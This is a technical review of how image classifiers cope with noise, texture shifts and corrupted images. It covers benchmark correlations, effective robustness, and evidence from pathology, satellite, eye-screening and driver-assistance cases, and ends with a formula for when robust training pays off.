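### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared only ResNet-50s to remove differences in architecture, a major confounder. They used 48 models, none trained on images from outside ImageNet, and excluded even variants with a different activation function. The set has one network with the original training, 12 with various augmentations, 10 with modern training recipes, 3 trained on stylised images, 1 with random, frozen filters and 6 trained mostly without labels. The remaining 15 differ from one another only in the type and size of the perturbations used in adversarial training.

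The researchers ran every test themselves on one system because published scores came from inconsistent procedures. For example, some others had resized and cropped the ImageNet-C files a second time, which removes detail.

For each network they measured:

- **Shape bias**, on the standard cue-conflict images.
- **Low-frequency score**. They low-passed the test images at cut-offs of 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the spectrum, divided the accuracy at each by clean accuracy, and averaged the four results.
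- **High-frequency score**, calculated the same way after removing those low frequencies instead.
- **Critical band**, the frequency range that Subramanian and colleagues measured with noise, described by its width, its centre and the peak sensitivity.

The original critical-band test uses a threshold of 50% accuracy. Many networks score below this on low-contrast images even without noise, so every frequency would count as critical for them. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore measured accuracy relative to accuracy on the noise-free, low-contrast images.

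The table shows ten of the 48 networks, with figures from Gavrikov and Keuper's appendix. ImageNet-C here includes the four extra corruptions. The limits for adversarial training are in brightness steps out of 255.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | Shape bias | Low-frequency score | High-frequency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 41.1% | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
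| Modern recipe (torchvision V2) | 80.3% | 50.0% | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Stylised images only | 60.2% | 39.8% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Noise | 67.2% | 44.4% | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| PRIME | 76.9% | 55.3% | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| AugMix with DeepAugment, another augmentation method | 75.8% | 59.5% | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.5 | 73.7% | 40.1% | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
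| Adversarial, limit 2 | 69.1% | 37.5% | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.00 |

### Which correlations survive

Gavrikov and Keuper calculated rank correlations between these measures and performance on four kinds of test: ordinary photographs, robustness, "concepts" such as sketches and cartoons, and adversarial perturbations. The robustness category averages results on ImageNet-C, Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar corruptions, and a set of unaltered photographs that ImageNet models often misclassify.

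Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Without the adversarially trained networks, it correlated significantly with only one of the other three categories, concepts, and that correlation was moderate. Its correlation with robustness was no longer significant. Three networks in the table have a shape bias between 0.51 and 0.54, and they score 44%, 60% and 38% on ImageNet-C.

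The low-frequency score is the clearest case where pooling all the networks is misleading, because it hides opposite trends in two groups. Across all 48 networks, the score had no meaningful correlation with robustness. The correlation was moderate and positive among networks without adversarial training, but negative among adversarially trained ones. In the last three rows of the table, the score rises from 0.73 to 0.78 while accuracy on ImageNet-C falls from 40% to 29%.

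This is consistent with the filtering experiments, because in an average over 19 corruptions, the losses in fog and low contrast partly cancel the gains under noise.

Networks with higher high-frequency scores had better results everywhere except under adversarial perturbations. This is surprising if relying on fine detail makes networks fragile. But the scores are very low. PRIME had the highest, 0.13, which means it labelled about a tenth of the high-passed images correctly. The benefit also levelled off or reversed once a network could use some fine detail. High-passed images look unlike anything in ordinary training data, so the score may partly measure tolerance of unfamiliar images, which heavy augmentation teaches. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that quirks of the dataset may be involved.

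Networks with a narrower critical band tended to be more accurate and more robust to corruptions. A wider band was associated with more adversarial robustness among adversarially trained networks, but with less among the others. Subramanian and colleagues' earlier finding matches only the result for adversarially trained networks. The band's centre did not predict accuracy or either kind of robustness, and peak sensitivity varied too little across networks to predict much.

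Six measures, four kinds of test and three groupings of the networks give 72 correlations. At a significance threshold of 0.05, three or four would appear significant by chance even if none were real, so the weaker correlations deserve little trust.

Clean accuracy was a better general predictor, with an average correlation of 0.79 with the other benchmarks, excluding stylised images and adversarial perturbations. But it is of little use for choosing between similar networks. Among those with clean accuracy between 75% and 78%, ImageNet-C accuracy ranges from 39.6% to 59.5%. They share an architecture and a source of training photographs, so the difference must come from how they were trained.

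### Effective robustness

If better classifiers do better on almost every test, a high score on altered images may only reflect general quality. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to separate robustness from general quality. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and several "natural shifts", meaning unmodified images from a different source. One of these, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure.

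They first fitted a curve to 78 ordinary models that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from clean accuracy *x*:

$$\beta(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(w\ln\frac{x}{1-x}+b\right)}}$$

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted images minus this prediction. Its relative robustness is the change in that accuracy from applying a robustness method.

If *w* is 1 and *b* is −0.5, an ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy should score 70.8% on the new photographs, and one with 75% should score 64.5%. Suppose the first model is retrained on noisy images and then scores 75% on clean images and 67% on the new ones. Its effective robustness is 67 − 64.5, or 2.5 points, but its relative robustness is 67 − 70.8, or −3.8 points. It does better on the new photographs than a typical model with 75% clean accuracy, but worse on both sets than it did before retraining. Adversarially trained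 models showed the same pattern on video frames, where effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one test and relative robustness averaged −8.5.

On ImageNetV2, clean accuracy predicted the scores of ordinary models almost perfectly. Models trained to resist corruptions rarely scored higher than their clean accuracy predicted, a margin called effective robustness. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. Training on more data was the main way to beat the prediction, but the gains were small and inconsistent. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories scored 2.1 points above its prediction, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below.

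The study became the standard argument that synthetic corruptions are a poor stand-in for real-world shifts, but its correlation of 0.24 supports only a narrower claim about ImageNetV2. That dataset has no added grain or deliberate change of texture, so there is little reason for noise training to help with it. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also varied by only a few points, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain. Synthetic training can carry over when the natural shift also changes surfaces, as in ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions. DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there, and one adversarially trained model had 22.7.

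### Models trained on web images

Web-trained models such as CLIP, which can classify ImageNet photographs without training on them, seemed to break the pattern because their accuracy on natural shifts was far above the curve. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that much of this gap came from using ImageNet as the only reference. Web-trained models have low ImageNet accuracy relative to their general ability, so the curve underestimates their accuracy on other tests. The researchers added a second reference test, drawn from the web data, and predicted accuracy from both.

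Using both references instead of the single one lowered the average effective robustness of models trained on 15 million LAION images from 6.0 points to 0.0. For ImageNet-R, it raised the share of variation that the prediction explained from 22% to 98%. Some larger downloaded models still beat the prediction on ImageNet-R by 7.5 points. The method requires known training data, which rules out most commercial models.

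Web-trained models are still more accurate on drawings, but the gain seems to come from their training data. Training images that closely resemble the test sets don't fully explain it, since *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports little loss after removing them. The variety of styles in the training data also matters. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy on sketches of categories never seen as sketches in training was 19.5% after training on natural images alone and 36.9% after training that included other categories in varied styles. Training on sketches of the tested categories gave 44.3%.

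Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) repeated the broader comparison in *Beyond Accuracy* with 326 models, including web-trained ones. They matched models so that each pair of groups differed mainly in one respect. The third column gives accuracy on ImageNet-C as a share of clean accuracy, and the fourth gives the same ratio for renditions, sketches, stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes.

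| Comparison | Clean accuracy | Kept on ImageNet-C | Kept on other styles | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, smaller → larger training set | 82% → 84% | 67% → 71% | 60% → 60% | 0.29 → 0.33 |
| Transformers, smaller → larger training set | 81% → 84% | 69% → 75% | 61% → 69% | 0.39 → 0.42 |
| Convolutional networks → transformers | 81% → 81% | 62% → 69% | 54% → 62% | 0.29 → 0.32 |
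| Ordinary → adversarial training | 82% → 74% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% | 0.29 → 0.72 |
| Ordinary → vision-language training | 81% → 74% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% | 0.35 → 0.56 |

The last row is a modern version of Taori and colleagues' result. Vision-language models lost no accuracy on average when the style changed, but they kept no more of their accuracy under corruption than ordinary models. Shape bias rose sharply in the last two rows without any gain on ImageNet-C.

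Hesse and colleagues report that models trained with three modern recipes, A1 to A3, kept only 4 to 6% of their accuracy on ImageNet-C, which looks wrong. Gavrikov and Keuper's ResNet-50, trained with the A1 recipe, scored 80.1% on clean images and 50.9% on ImageNet-C, so it kept 64%. The most likely explanation seems to be that the two groups prepared the test images differently. With 19 models per recipe, the problem could affect about a sixth of the study's 326 models, which makes its overall correlations with corruption robustness unreliable. The matched comparisons in the table are probably more reliable.

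Web-trained models also differ from one another. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two MetaCLIP models of the same design. The one with the larger training set failed on 22.0% of moderately corrupted images, and the other failed on 25.8%. But their failure rates on ImageNet-R differed by only 1.2 percentage points.

### Real shifts that resemble corruptions

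Synthetic tests predict robustness to natural shifts better when the natural shift is itself a kind of corruption. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found a strong correlation between mean performance under simulated weather and in photographs of real bad weather. The task was segmentation, which labels every pixel. Because the comparison used raw performance, part of the correlation may only reflect that good models do well on both.

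*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 pictures taken with a real camera under varied lighting, sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers, including web-trained ones, on ImageNet-ES and a similar set of photographed prints. They made 18 synthetically corrupted copies of each original, averaged the probability that a classifier assigned to the correct label, and ranked the images by that average from lowest to highest.

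Under mild conditions, the fifth of images ranked riskiest using their synthetic copies contained 67% of the failures on pictures taken from a screen and 45% of those on prints. The fifth with the lowest classifier confidence on the clean image contained 58% and 36%, and a random fifth would contain 20%. The synthetic copies therefore help predict failures, though the clean image already provides most of that information. Under the harshest print conditions, the risk ranking was close to chance.

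This predicts which images a given model will fail on. Predicting which model will do best is harder, and Wei and colleagues found that the benefit of the synthetic responses for that task depended on the target and the baseline. Taori and colleagues' finding therefore still holds for an average corruption score used as a general measure of robustness, but not for synthetic tests that resemble the expected conditions.

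### Which properties predict behaviour under noise

The best predictor of a classifier's accuracy under noise is its accuracy on images with similar noise of similar strength. Strength matters because the ranking of classifiers can change with it, as *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports for the contrast corruption in ImageNet-C.

Among properties of the model itself, the training images are the best-supported predictor of robustness. ResNet-50s with nearly equal clean accuracy differ by up to 20 points on ImageNet-C depending on their training. Training is also a cause of robustness, because the noise-augmentation trials raised accuracy under noise by changing only the training images. Clean accuracy predicts robustness when models differ widely in quality, but it is almost no help in choosing between models at 76% and 77%.

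Shape bias, the high-frequency score and the width of the critical band have only been shown to correlate with robustness, and in some groups of models they do not. The transformers' seven-point advantage is also not clearly due to their architecture, because Hesse and colleagues matched the models by size but had less control over other differences. Filtering experiments show that relying on low frequencies can reduce errors under noise, but a network's low-frequency score is a poor guide to its robustness unless one also knows how the network was trained.

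## Evidence from medical, driving and satellite imaging

When a hospital replaces its slide scanner, the colour, sharpness and grain of its images can all change together. No single benchmark corruption reproduces that combination, so results on ImageNet-C need checking against images from working equipment. Researchers can alter such images by computer to isolate one change, but the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. They can also compare images from two scanners, cameras or sites, where the differences are real but usually involve several image properties at once. Reports on systems in use describe real consequences, but often in too little detail to identify the cause.

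### Fragile features in medical images

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* tests how much medical image classifiers rely on nonrobust features and how they perform on corrupted images. Nonrobust features are predictive patterns that a tiny adversarial perturbation can reverse. The researchers used five datasets from MedMNIST, a group of small medical image datasets that includes tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. They shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels.

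For each collection, the researchers trained three copies of a wide ResNet. They trained the first in the ordinary way and the second adversarially. Adversarial training penalised the model for changing its output when an adversary altered each pixel value by up to four brightness steps out of 255, which discouraged it from using fragile features. They trained the third on images that had been adversarially perturbed towards a false label and given that label, so it could learn only from fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues had done the same with photographs.

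The tests used clean images and MedMNIST-C, which applies noise, blur, compression, contrast changes and other corruptions to the same images. The scores are balanced accuracies, which weight every category equally, however common it is.

| | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Corrupted, ordinary training | Corrupted, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
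| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The retinal scans fall into four categories, so an accuracy of 27.7% is barely better than guessing. Across the five collections, discouraging fragile features lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on clean images and raised it by 8 to 33 points on corrupted ones in most cases. The exception was the chest X-rays, where adversarial training did not give the best result under corruption.

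The network limited to fragile features scored 59.2% on clean tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on clean chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. On corrupted images, it did only slightly better than chance in four of the five collections. Medical images therefore contain fragile patterns that help a network classify clean images but are almost no help once the images are corrupted.

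The better choice of network depends on how often images are corrupted. If corruption affects all categories equally, the adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy when more than about 24% of retinal scans, or 37% of tissue images, are as damaged as those in MedMNIST-C. Below those shares, it loses more accuracy on clean images than it gains on corrupted ones.

The researchers attribute the ordinary network's losses to fragile features, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of those features, because adversarial training also makes a network respond more smoothly to small changes in general. A method that takes less computation might also work. The researchers acknowledge that training a network specifically to withstand the test corruptions could narrow the gap, but they did not try it. On ImageNet, noise augmentation improved robustness with almost no loss of clean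 accuracy, while adversarial training made results on ImageNet-C worse, so the medical result is not a general argument for adversarial training.

Image size also limits the conclusions. At 32 pixels, much of the fine texture that a pathologist sees in a slide is lost before training starts. The researchers used one type of convolutional network and expect similar trends for transformers and larger images, but they did not test either.

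### Sensor, resolution and compression in satellite images

Land-cover classifiers are probably especially sensitive to changes in texture, since those that Burgert and colleagues tested relied heavily on it. But Burgert and colleagues altered the images by computer and did not test images from a different satellite. The corrupted satellite images in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* have the same limitation. Both studies support the prediction that new sensors will cause errors, but neither measured how many.

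The effect of a new sensor depends heavily on how much ground one pixel covers. At 30 cm per pixel, crop rows 75 cm apart repeat every 2.5 pixels and form a fine striped texture. At 50 cm per pixel, they repeat every 1.5 pixels, and the sensor can't record them correctly because a pattern needs at least two pixels per repeat. Unless the optics blur the rows away first, aliasing makes them appear as false stripes 1.5 m apart. The same aliasing affects downsampling inside a network. At 10 m per pixel, the field becomes a patch of almost uniform colour.

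All three images can be free of noise and have the same correct label, so the difference between them is a texture shift. Enlarging the 10 m image to match the others does not restore the rows. A classifier that had learned to recognise the crop by its rows would have to rely on colour instead, which varies with the season, the sunlight and the sensor's response. The closest experimental evidence comes from the photographs of ground types described earlier, where shrinking the images made a network depend more on average colour.

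Compression can erase the same patterns. JPEG divides the strength of each wave in a small block of pixels by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 20, a faint crop-row pattern of strength 8 gives 0.4 and rounds to zero, while a road edge of strength 60 gives 3 and is kept. Dodge and Karam found that networks tolerated heavy JPEG compression, but they tested everyday photographs with strong outlines. The finding may not hold for land cover, where the faint pattern is often the main evidence for the label.

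### Simulated weather on the road

Driving systems need object detectors, networks that draw a box around each car or pedestrian and label it. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis and colleagues (2019) built a test of how well detectors work on corrupted images, using winter driving as their motivating example. They also wrote two reusable programs, one that corrupts any image and one that redraws any dataset in different artistic styles. Researchers can use the second to train detectors on stylised images, as Geirhos and colleagues did with classifiers.

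This design keeps the street, vehicles and camera position the same, so any drop in the score must come from the corruption. Detectors may share the weaknesses of classifiers, since the detector RetinaNet also did worse without high frequencies in the filtering experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Real fog is harder to imitate than sensor noise because its effect depends on distance. In uniform fog, an object with contrast *C*<sub>0</sub> in clear air has at distance *d* a contrast of

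$$C(d)=C_0\,e^{-\beta d}$$

where β describes how dense the fog is. Suppose that visibility is 100 m, meaning that an object at that distance keeps 5% of its contrast. Then β is 0.03 per metre, a car 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast, and a car 80 m away keeps 9%.

A program that adds simulated weather to any photograph has no distance data, so it can't fade distant cars more than near ones in this way. A detector could pass the simulated test and still miss a distant car, which is the one the driver has time to brake for. Simulated weather can still help in choosing between models, as the earlier comparison of segmentation networks in simulated and real bad weather suggests.

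### Real light and real cameras

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* created ImageNet-ES with a camera in a dark room instead of simulation. The researchers displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen, ten from each of 200 ImageNet categories, and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on or off. They used the camera's automatic exposure for some pictures. For the others, they set the shutter speed, the aperture (the width of the lens opening) and the ISO setting, which brightens the image and can add noise.

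The usual digital augmentations did not cover these changes well. Adding pictures from the camera to the training data, alongside digitally altered ones, improved robustness on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C. With suitable camera settings, the convolutional network EfficientNet performed about as well as much larger transformers. The settings that gave the best predictions did not necessarily produce the images that looked best to people.

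In the test set, the longest exposure is 250 times the shortest, the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much light as the narrowest, and the highest ISO setting is 64 times the lowest. The brightest combination of settings is about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, ignoring the limited range of brightness an image file can record. Many pictures must come out almost black or almost white, and the researchers note that some have lost the features needed to recognise the object.

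Wrong exposure probably causes a large share of the errors on ImageNet-ES, so a single score on the benchmark gives little information about grain. The benchmark also leaves out the motion blur that a slow shutter usually causes, because the camera captured still photographs on a screen.

Most objects reflect light rather than emitting it as a screen does, so *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a set of 192,000 pictures of objects that do not emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these are photographs of printed images under six kinds of lighting, compared with two in the original ImageNet-ES.

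Printing strongly affects the results. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 of the same source images and photographed them with their own equipment. They varied only the print size and lens zoom. At the smaller size, a source image 500 pixels wide is 2.1 cm wide in print, while the larger prints are all 13 cm wide.

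The table gives accuracy averaged over 12 model configurations. The Lens method chooses the camera's exposure based on the classifier's confidence. The last column gives the accuracy with the best exposure for each image and model, chosen in hindsight, so it is an upper limit.

| | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best exposure in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES-Diverse, same 20 images | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
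| Small prints | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| Large prints | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Enlarging the prints raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points, although the source images, lights and camera stayed the same. The small prints had lost fine detail and showed more printing artefacts. Some of the apparent sensitivity to light in such a benchmark may therefore be a response to how the prints were made. The ranking of methods also changed. Lens beat automatic exposure by almost 21 points on the released benchmark but did slightly worse than automatic exposure in all four new set-ups.

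Twenty images are a small sample, and Yuan and colleagues could not match the original lighting exactly, so the gap between the first row and the others could have several causes. The effect of print size is better supported because the four new set-ups differ in so few ways.

They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three lighting conditions. With automatic exposure, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 50.0%, and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 66.7%. That difference is two of the twelve combinations of object and lighting, far too few to establish that the training helped.

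### A change of hospital

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue to make cell structures stand out, usually with dyes that turn nuclei blue-purple and much of the rest pink, and then scan the slides. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) explains that a slide's appearance varies with the laboratory's staining procedure, staining fluids and imaging equipment.

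Camelyon17, a collection of stained lymph-node slides from five Dutch medical centres, has become a common test of this problem. A derived version, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains 455,954 patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and a classifier has to decide whether each patch contains tumour tissue. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) describes a typical split, in which three centres supply the source data and the other two are used only for evaluation. This tests the classifier on new sites, although all five centres belong to the same original collection.

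*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows samples of the same biological class from different centres side by side. Samples from one centre (UMCU) are markedly more purple than those from another (RUMC).

An overall purple tint changes an image at the lowest spatial frequency, while a sharper or blurrier scanner mainly changes the highest frequencies. Images from different hospitals can differ in both ways, so a method that makes a network ignore fine grain addresses only some of the differences.

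A network can also learn to use tint as a shortcut. Suppose that a training set contains equal numbers of tumour and healthy patches from two centres, and that 80% of the tumour patches come from the centre with purple slides and 80% of the healthy patches from the centre with pinker slides. A network that calls every purple patch a tumour and every pinker patch healthy would be right 80% of the time without using cell shape. At a new hospital where every slide is purple, it would do no better than guessing on an equal mix of tumour and healthy tissue. Discarding colour altogether is risky, because most of the medical classifiers that Burgert and colleagues tested needed it.

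The problem persists in larger models. Pathology foundation models learn general features from large collections of slides, and developers then adapt them to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* compares ten of these models and reports that their robustness to differences between centres varies widely, so developers can't assume that a model is robust just because it is a foundation model.

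A comparison between hospitals can't isolate the effect of the scanner, because hospitals also differ in other ways, such as their patients and how their laboratories prepare tissue. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, addressed this with a dataset from multiple scanners. They found that foundation models still have scanner bias, meaning that a model's output for the same tissue can vary with the machine that scanned it.

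Their remedy, ScanGen, adds a contrastive term to the training error while a model is being adapted to a task. A contrastive term trains a network to produce similar features for images that belong together and different features for images that don't. If two scans of the same tissue are treated as belonging together, the network has to find features that both scanners preserve. Carloni and colleagues report that ScanGen reduces scanner bias.

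*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) extends the approach to the foundation models themselves. Training a small update on public images of matched tissue made the models more robust and improved their performance on most of the tasks tested.

This gain is consistent with the theoretical trade-off, which arises when a network stops using a genuinely predictive feature. The tint of a laboratory's slides is a poor predictor of disease, so ignoring it may not reduce accuracy. But some tasks did not improve, possibly because the update removed useful colour information along with the bias.

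Matched scans provide the strongest causal evidence in this group because they show the same tissue scanned on different machines. However, they do not isolate the effect of texture, because two scanners can differ in colour, sharpness, noise and compression at once.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early screening lets doctors treat the damage in time. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) evaluates a system that checks eye photographs for this damage. The researchers observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, and the company worked with the Thai Ministry of Public Health.

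The system rejected photographs that were too poor to grade, and clinics then sent those patients to a specialist. This design is cautious, since a rejection is usually safer than a confident wrong answer. Poor images then lead to extra travel and appointments instead of misdiagnosis, including for people with healthy eyes.

Accuracy on graded images does not account for rejected photographs. If nurses photograph 100 patients and the system rejects 20 of the photographs and labels 95% of the others correctly, only 76 patients get a correct answer, although a report could state the accuracy as 95%. A looser quality threshold would reject fewer photographs but admit images that the classifier is more likely to mislabel.

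Beede and colleagues identified several social and environmental factors that affected the system's performance and the nurses' work. Observation and interviews are good for finding problems that a laboratory test would miss, but determining how many photographs failed because of darkness, blur or grain would require a technical examination of the images.

A larger Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for diabetic eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight.

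That combined figure does not separate out the referrals that resulted from image quality alone, so it cannot be read as a failure rate. Retina specialists also reviewed every image as a safety measure. The study is therefore strong evidence that the system could work within a supervised programme, but weaker evidence of how it would perform without specialists to catch its errors.

### Driver assistance in fog and glare

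Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road and requires driver supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the camera images were no longer clear enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether that software detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time.

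According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes. It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's opening document for the engineering analysis puts the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

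In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an updated version of the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company also described gaps in its data, which NHTSA thinks may have led to under-reporting.

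The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when the regulator sent Tesla the 24-part *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) highlights one item, a demand for material about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The article describes an engineering analysis as the agency's last investigative step.

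NHTSA also requests measurements that are missing from the public record. The agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how many training and test examples show these conditions, and how often the visibility detector raises false alarms or misses a problem. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed a visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

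The agency has also requested monthly mileage for each driving mode. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate without such figures, because the vehicles differ in how much they drive with FSD and how often they encounter fog or glare.

Glare and fog are mostly low-frequency changes that spread light over broad areas of the image, and fog also reduces contrast. Research on high-frequency noise therefore has little direct bearing on these crashes. In several trials, noise augmentation left accuracy in fog almost unchanged or made it worse, so it is not an obvious remedy. Strong glare can also saturate part of the sensor, and no change to the network can recover detail the camera did not record.

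FSD also does much more than classify images. It has to detect objects, track them, project a path, control the car and alert a driver, who then has to react. A failure at any of these steps, or at several together, can cause a crash. Even where the system never detected the vehicle ahead, the published documents do not show whether the cause was low contrast, saturated pixels or something else in the network's processing.

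### Traced and inferred causes

No published account of the Thai clinics or the Tesla crashes traces a particular failure to high-frequency noise or a texture shift. Poor image quality led to rejections in the clinics, but the published findings do not break those rejections down by type of image damage. In the crash investigation, the suspected conditions are glare and airborne obscurants, and the regulator has not yet reached a conclusion about them.

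The hospital evidence is stronger but still relies partly on inference. When a classifier does worse at a new centre where the slides have a different tint, staining is a plausible explanation, but patients and tissue preparation may differ too. Researchers can use matched scans to show that the scanner matters, but to show that its grain or sharpness matters, they would have to change that property alone.

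There is convincing evidence that a disturbance caused a particular error if removing it corrects the label and adding it to a clean picture of the same subject brings the error back. A clinic can try this by photographing the same eye again with better light and a steadier camera. Crash investigators have to work from recorded video, and they have no clear-weather recording of the same moment.

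## Deciding whether a classifier is reliable enough to deploy

A developer has to decide whether to deploy a classifier before seeing its errors in use, usually from two test scores per model: accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones. When one model scores higher on clean images and another on corrupted ones, as happened with the retinal scans and tissue slides, the choice depends on what proportion of the images in use will be corrupted.

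### The share of corrupted images at which robustness pays

Suppose a robust model has *L* points less clean accuracy than an ordinary one and *G* points more accuracy on corrupted images. If a share *p* of the images is corrupted, the robust model gains *pG* points overall and loses (1 − *p*)*L*. It therefore has higher overall accuracy when

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

Rusak and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on clean and corrupted images, and the figures here exclude the three noise corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on clean images and raised it by 4.8 points on corrupted ones, so it improves overall accuracy when more than 0.2 / (0.2 + 4.8), or 4%, of the images are corrupted. Training with correlated adversarial noise and stylised images lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on clean images and raised it by 8.3 points on corrupted ones, so the threshold rises to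 2.0 / (2.0 + 8.3), or about 19%.

Both thresholds compare a robust network with the ordinary one. A developer who can choose among all of them needs the overall accuracies, which follow from the same scores:

| Share of images corrupted | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial noise and stylised images | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| 10% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 71.8% | 74.8% |
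| 25% | 67.7% | 68.7% | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 64.0% |

When 25% of images are corrupted, training on adversarial noise and stylised images beats ordinary training but is worse than training on plain Gaussian noise, which it overtakes only above 34%. AugMix is ahead in every row because it improved scores on both clean and corrupted images. If the corruption is sensor noise, however, noise training is better once more than about 9% of the images are noisy, because AugMix scores about 17 points lower than the noise-trained network on Gaussian noise and only 1.6 points higher on clean images.

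The 4% threshold is quite uncertain because it depends on a small loss of accuracy on clean images. A loss of 0.2 points is 100 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and in another test by Rusak and colleagues, the noise-trained network was slightly better on clean images (75.3% against 75.2%). The threshold would be zero with no loss and 11% with a loss of 0.6 points.

The gain is also an average over 12 corruptions. Noise training lowered accuracy in fog, so it would never help at a site where fog is the only problem. The gain is usually smaller when corruption is mild. If the gain from adversarial noise and stylised images were halved, the threshold for using them would rise from 19% to 33%. A developer should therefore measure *L* and *G* on images from the intended equipment and estimate *p* from a sample of real use.

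### Unequal costs and faulty cameras

The formula treats every error as equally bad. If an error on a corrupted image matters *r* times as much as one on a clean image, the threshold becomes *L* / (*L* + *rG*). Suppose errors on a security camera's grainy night images matter five times as much as errors on its daytime images. Adversarial noise with stylised images would then be worth using if night images made up more than 5% of the total, instead of 19%. If night errors mattered only a fifth as much as daytime errors, the threshold would be 55%.

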